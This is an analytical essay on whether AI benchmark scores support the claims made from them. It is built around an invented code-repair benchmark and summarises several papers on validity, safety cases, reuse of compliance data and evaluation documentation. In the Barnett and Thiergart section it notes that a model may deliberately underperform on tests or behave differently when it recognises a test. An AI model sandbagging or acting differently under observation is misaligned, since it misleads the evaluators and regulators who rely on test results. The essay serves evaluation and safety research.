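An evaluator can apply the rule by starting with a claim and looking for evidence, or by starting with a measurement and asking which claims it supports. Koyejo (2025) describes both routes in *From Measurement to Meaning*, a talk on the same framework. People might make four claims based on Y's score of 60, and the firm's claim is the third.

| Claim about Y | Evidence needed beyond the 500 attempts |
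|---|---|
| It solved 60 of these 100 repairs on all five attempts | None, if the tests graded correctly |
| It would solve the same 60 again | More attempts at those repairs |
| It can do the firm's routine repairs with nobody checking | Repairs from the firm's own code, and a check for other damage |
| It is a dependable programmer | Tasks other than repair, such as designing software |

The second claim is only slightly riskier than the first. Suppose Y always solves 50 of the 60 repairs, and the other 10 come from a group of 20 that it solves 87% of the time, half of which it happened to solve on all five attempts. On a sixth attempt at all 60, it would succeed on about 59.

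The third claim is much riskier because it concerns different repairs. In the template from *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities*, an evaluator measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. In the first claim, the population is the 100 repairs, and the evaluator only has to describe them. In the third, it is every routine fault in the firm's software, and the evaluator has to infer from a sample how Y would do. Suppose 30 of the 100 repairs are in the firm's programming language, and Y solved 12 of those every time, along with 48 of the other 70. Y still scores 60% overall, but it scores 40% on repairs in the firm's language, which is the figure that matters to the firm.

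### What 445 benchmarks reported

Most published benchmarks come with only part of such an argument. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024. They used a language model to screen the papers that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable new benchmark.

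- Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- In 12.3%, the authors took all their questions from whatever datasets were readily available.
- Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models.
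- Just over half, 53.4%, gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

These figures describe what the papers reported, so a benchmark with no published defence may still be a good one, although its readers have no way to know. The review also depends on judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may include some of those that buyers see most often.

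Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented repair benchmark.

| Recommendation | What the makers of the repair benchmark could do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say whether a repair must leave other features intact |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check that no attempt failed just because of its format |
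| Build a representative dataset | Sample repairs from a stated range of projects, and reword some of them |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say which repairs come from older benchmarks, and compare scores on old and new ones |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some repairs private, in case developers train on the public ones |
| Compare models statistically | Give a margin of error for each total |
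| Analyse errors | Find out why Y never solves 20 of the repairs |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why these repairs represent the work that the claim is about |

The statistical advice alone would change how the firm reads its results. Y solved 60 repairs on every attempt, and Z solved 50. If the repairs are a random sample from a much larger set, and we treat the two totals as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from Y being 4 repairs behind to 24 ahead. A repair-by-repair comparison might narrow this range, because both models attempted the same tasks. Without that comparison, the firm can't rule out that Z, at a third of the price, is at least as dependable as Y.

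Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They find the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although training on similar material has probably inflated scores over time. They are more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning in general, because its makers didn't separate reasoning from reading comprehension. As Salaudeen and colleagues would expect, a test can support a narrow claim better than a broad one.

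### Declaring the assumptions

When evaluators can't get a model to do something in a test, people may conclude that the model is safe, which is a particular problem for regulators. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions that must hold for that conclusion to follow. Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts.

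For a model that already exists, they list three assumptions: evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test task also can't do the dangerous task, and evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

The second assumption fails for the repair benchmark in the hospital scenario. A model might be able to exploit a flaw that it couldn't repair, or it might help an attacker trick an employee into giving up a password, which requires no flaw. Even if success at repairs is a reason for suspicion, failure is poor evidence that the model couldn't help with an attack.

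Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify the three assumptions for risks from human misuse, but not yet for risks from a model that acts harmfully by itself.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harmful action by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators considered every threat | Perhaps defensible with expert help, though harder against states | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
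| Failing the test means failing the dangerous task | Perhaps defensible if evaluators know the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how to defend, because the model may succeed in an inhuman way |
| Evaluators brought out the full ability | Perhaps defensible if evaluators have more access than attackers | Unclear how to defend, because the model may deliberately underperform |

The last row also affects ordinary capability scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) argues that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case a score supports claims only about test conditions unless evaluators have evidence about ordinary use.

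Developers also use tests to predict what their next model will do. They look for a *precursor*, a lesser ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This method rests on seven assumptions. Evaluators must foresee the threats from future models, choose good test tasks for the precursors and bring out those abilities fully. The dangerous ability must not be able to appear without its precursors, and the gap between them must be wide enough to notice. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable, and their forecasts must be accurate.

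Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to track the causes of progress, at least if they have to report them honestly. They don't think anyone can yet show rigorously that precursor abilities must appear before dangerous ones, or that the gap is wide enough for tests to catch the precursor first. For example, if a developer tests its model each time the computing power used in training quadruples, and the dangerous ability needs three times as much computing power as the precursor, both could appear between two tests. Forecasters also had no track record when the paper came out in November 2024, and there may be few generations of models in which to build one.

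Barnett and Thiergart would stop development of high-risk systems unless experts judge that the assumptions very probably hold. They think nobody can yet defend the assumption of full elicitation for autonomous harm, so a regulator who adopted their rule would have to halt any high-risk model whose safety case relied on it. Some supporters will consider that the right result. A regulator who disagrees could still require the list of assumptions and allow for doubt with a safety margin, as the EU's Code does for its capability tiers.

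Declaring an assumption lets outside experts know what to check, though the assumption may still be false. Barnett and Thiergart would keep running evaluations whose assumptions nobody can defend, because the results are still informative. They object only to using those results as proof of safety.

### Whether the measure predicts anything

The firm may care less about what "dependable" means than about whether it can use the score of 60 to predict which repairs will fail. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) describes this kind of evidence as showing whether a score predicts performance in real deployment.

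Suppose that over three months the firm gives Y 100 repairs of the kinds it solved every time and 100 of other kinds, and checks them all. If 4 of the first group fail and 35 of the second, the measure is clearly useful. The firm needs both groups to learn this. If it gives Y only the recommended kinds, it will see 4 failures in 100 but won't know whether Y would have done just as well on the others. Many firms will lack this comparison, because they won't want to give a model work it will probably get wrong.

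A measure can also predict well for a reason that doesn't last. If larger models are better at both history trivia and software repair, a trivia score will predict repair ability well. That will stop when a developer releases a small model trained mostly on code. A firm that relied on the correlation without asking what the score measured would have no warning.

Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, which makes it harder to predict how agents will perform with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues, cited by Caban, compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shopping tasks in τ-Bench. Agents' success rates changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.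 Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulated results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop would need to know who its customers are before it could rely on such a score.

Caban argues that weaknesses at different stages of an evaluation multiply. If the evaluation keeps 70% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 80% when a model plays the user and 75% at grading, the result keeps at most 42%. The formula is a useful warning against judging each stage alone, but Caban presents it as a heuristic. He also couldn't quantify the grading stage for any of the benchmark set-ups he examined, so an evaluator can't yet use the formula to correct a score.

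Regulators have the most trouble with predictive evidence because the harms they worry about are rare. The firm needed 59 successes in a row to show that Y's failure rate was probably below 5%. By the same arithmetic, showing that fewer than one use in a million leads to a serious attack would take about three million harmless uses in a row. Also, if a regulator requires a safeguard because of a test result and no attack follows, nobody can tell from the record whether the safeguard worked or the warning was mistaken. A regulator can instead check whether the score predicts a nearer outcome, such as a successful attack on a realistic copy of a hospital's network. This evidence is weaker, but it is available before anyone gets hurt.

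### Agreement among the people affected

Someone has to choose which outcome a measure should predict, and the people affected by the results may want a different one. The small firm's programmers might ask for readable code, and its customers might care most about not losing data. None of the three columns in the repair results covers readability or data loss.

Consulting the people a definition concerns can improve it by adding what experts miss. Wallach and colleagues describe a case from their own work in industry, in which experts listed the kinds of language that demean people but left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". People with disabilities might point out this omission.

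Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, published in August, make a more radical case. They argue that benchmarks often serve the purposes of well-funded companies, even though researchers, regulators, journalists and the public all rely on them. Leaderboards reward the winners with publicity, trust and investment, so researchers direct their work towards whatever the leading benchmarks measure. Branford and Kraft analyse the results using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's "faces of oppression", and find four of the five in benchmarking:

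- Exploitation, because many people work to improve scores while a few large companies are best placed to turn the gains into products.
- Marginalisation, because researchers without large computing budgets, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness, because users have to accept scores that they can't audit or contest.
- Cultural imperialism, because one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everybody.

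They cite an earlier study in which Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering datasets and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. They also cite FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, and the two organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

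Branford and Kraft call the result an *avoidable structural injustice*, meaning that it arises largely from ordinary, well-meant decisions but that powerful organisations could change it. They want evaluation to be local, recurring and open to challenge, and they want regulators to provide places where people can argue about what to measure. In their view, public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena don't meet this standard, because visitors can't debate the criteria and companies can use the votes to improve their own products without paying for the work.

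I find Branford and Kraft's argument about whose purposes benchmarks serve stronger than some of their conclusions about what models can do. They say that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack validity evidence, and urge scepticism about near-human reasoning. But a weak benchmark leaves an ability unproven without showing that the model lacks it. Bean and colleagues, whose review Branford and Kraft rely on, found GSM8K generally valid despite several omissions.

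Agreeing on what to measure doesn't make the measurements accurate. The programmers and customers may all accept "no lost data" as part of dependability, but the tests may still fail to detect lost data. Local measures are also harder to compare. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards and want people with conflicting views to test those standards. They offer no evidence on whether groups that choose measures this way make better decisions. The small firm would still lose less time by consulting its programmers for an hour than by discovering their objections after a month of unreadable code.

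### Using a measure for a second audience

People often reuse a measure because the data already exist. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of driverless cars. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report the miles driven and the number of disengagements, which are times when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports describe each company's own testing and are not meant for comparing companies. A company that tests on difficult streets may report more disengagements per mile than one that stays on quiet roads, even if its cars are better.

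The federal road safety agency also collects crash reports. These help it notice dangerous incidents, but they don't include the distance each fleet drove. Companies differ in how much they learn about crashes, and one crash can produce several reports. Lin and colleagues identify five problems with using such data to compare safety. The right-hand column shows how the same problems could arise if the small firm chose a model by comparing the incident reports developers send to a regulator.

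| Mismatch | In driving data | In the firm's choice of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement is an event, not a level of safety | The reports count serious harms, but the firm wants working repairs |
| Exposure | Crash counts omit the distance driven | The counts omit how often people used each model |
| Domain | Results from one set of roads may not hold on another | The incidents happened in security tests, but the firm sells accounting software |
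| Capture | Companies differ in which crashes they learn about | One developer reads its logs, another waits for complaints |
| Governance | The operator has the best data and a stake in the result | Developers help decide what counts as an incident |

A difference in how much two models are used can alone reverse a comparison of their incident counts. Suppose the developer of X reports 12 incidents and the developer of Z reports 4. If people used X for six million tasks and Z for one million, X had 2 incidents per million tasks and Z had 4. If the developer of Z also missed half its incidents, the true gap is wider. A firm that chose Z for its low count would get more incidents per task, and would still know nothing about repairs.

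Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, which states the claim first and then the evidence it needs, including the population, the number of opportunities for failure and how the data were collected. Kusano and colleagues came closer to this standard when they compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless service with a benchmark for human drivers. The comparison depended on Waymo's own mileage data, so the company with the best evidence also had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would keep operators involved, but require openness about methods and, where possible, independent replication. They also want developers to plan for later evaluations before release, because the number of uses can't be reconstructed if no one counted them.

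Their paper is a position piece on one industry, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested the contract and that it may not transfer fully to other systems. But the basic rule has wider support. Wallach and colleagues say that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. If the regulator uses the firm's repair results, or the firm uses the regulator's, it must argue for their validity again, starting from the concept it wants to measure, even though the repair attempts are the same.

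### What published results leave out

To make a new argument, a reader needs to know how the original evaluator ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public tool in June that gathers this information from leaderboards, benchmark descriptions and evaluation records. The cards draw mostly on material that is already public, whereas the Eval Factsheets ask evaluators to fill in answers.

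Each card traces a score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. For instance, a card traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in an index from Artificial Analysis. A card for Y would give the scoring rule as either "solved at least once" or "solved all five times", so readers would be less likely to confuse the 80 with the 60.

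The cards also show whether the basic settings needed to repeat the test are available, how much of the expected documentation exists, who reported the score, and whether results from different set-ups or organisations diverge. Technical readers can see the missing settings by name. A summary view for regulators and other non-specialists replaces the names with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

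Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and found large gaps:

- In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting was missing. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the setting for randomness from 93.9%.
- For agent benchmarks, every result lacked the plan and the limits of the evaluation.
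- On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers 0.0%.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. This was true of only 7.2% of all the pairs reported by both developers and outsiders, or by several outsiders, so the size of the problem depends on how one counts.

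These figures describe only the public record. A developer may have careful notes that it didn't publish, and some models don't let users set the randomness. The collection also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and frontier-scale models. Still, a buyer has to work from what is public. If Y's developer published the 60 without the token limit, the firm couldn't tell whether its own cheaper settings would produce the same result.

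### Whether documentation is enough

Some evaluators might object that good documentation makes a separate justification unnecessary. They might argue that they can't foresee every reader's purpose, so they should record exactly what they did and let readers decide what it means. This objection has considerable merit. The maker of the repair benchmark doesn't know what language the small firm uses, and a long defence of the test for other purposes wouldn't help the firm.

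But a complete record can describe a bad measure. Suppose an evaluator measures programming skill by counting the lines of code that a model writes per minute. They could publish every prompt, setting and log, and anyone could repeat the test and get the same number. The line count would still be a poor measure, since a good programmer often fixes a fault by deleting code. Reuel and colleagues recognise this limit when they describe their documentation signal as a measure of adequacy, not rigour, and the cards assign no grades.

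*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions write a *Validity Case*, a reasoned account of the evidence for each important claim, including unstated ones, such as those implied by a screen that presents a score as a recommendation. The system's provider would supply evidence of its abilities and known limits. The organisation using the system would have to show that this evidence applies to its setting and to the decision it plans to make. An assessor would then examine whether the evidence supports that use. Where feasible, the standard of evidence would be set before testing.

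When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, the proposal also advises asking whether the same action is justified under each of them. Suppose the firm knows only that Y fails on between 1% and 5% of its repairs, and wants it to do ten a night unattended. At least one repair would fail on about one night in ten at the 1% rate, and on about four nights in ten at the 5% rate. If the firm can cope with one bad night a week, unattended repairs are justified at the lower rate but not at the higher one. It then needs a reviewer or more evidence, and further detail about the original 500 attempts would not be enough.

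Dividing the work this way answers the objection fairly well, because the benchmark's maker has to defend only its own claims. The small firm, however, may not have the staff to do its part. Y's developer can save the firm from repeating the original test by publishing the prompts, the token limit and the result of every attempt, but someone at the firm still has to find the 59 old bugs.
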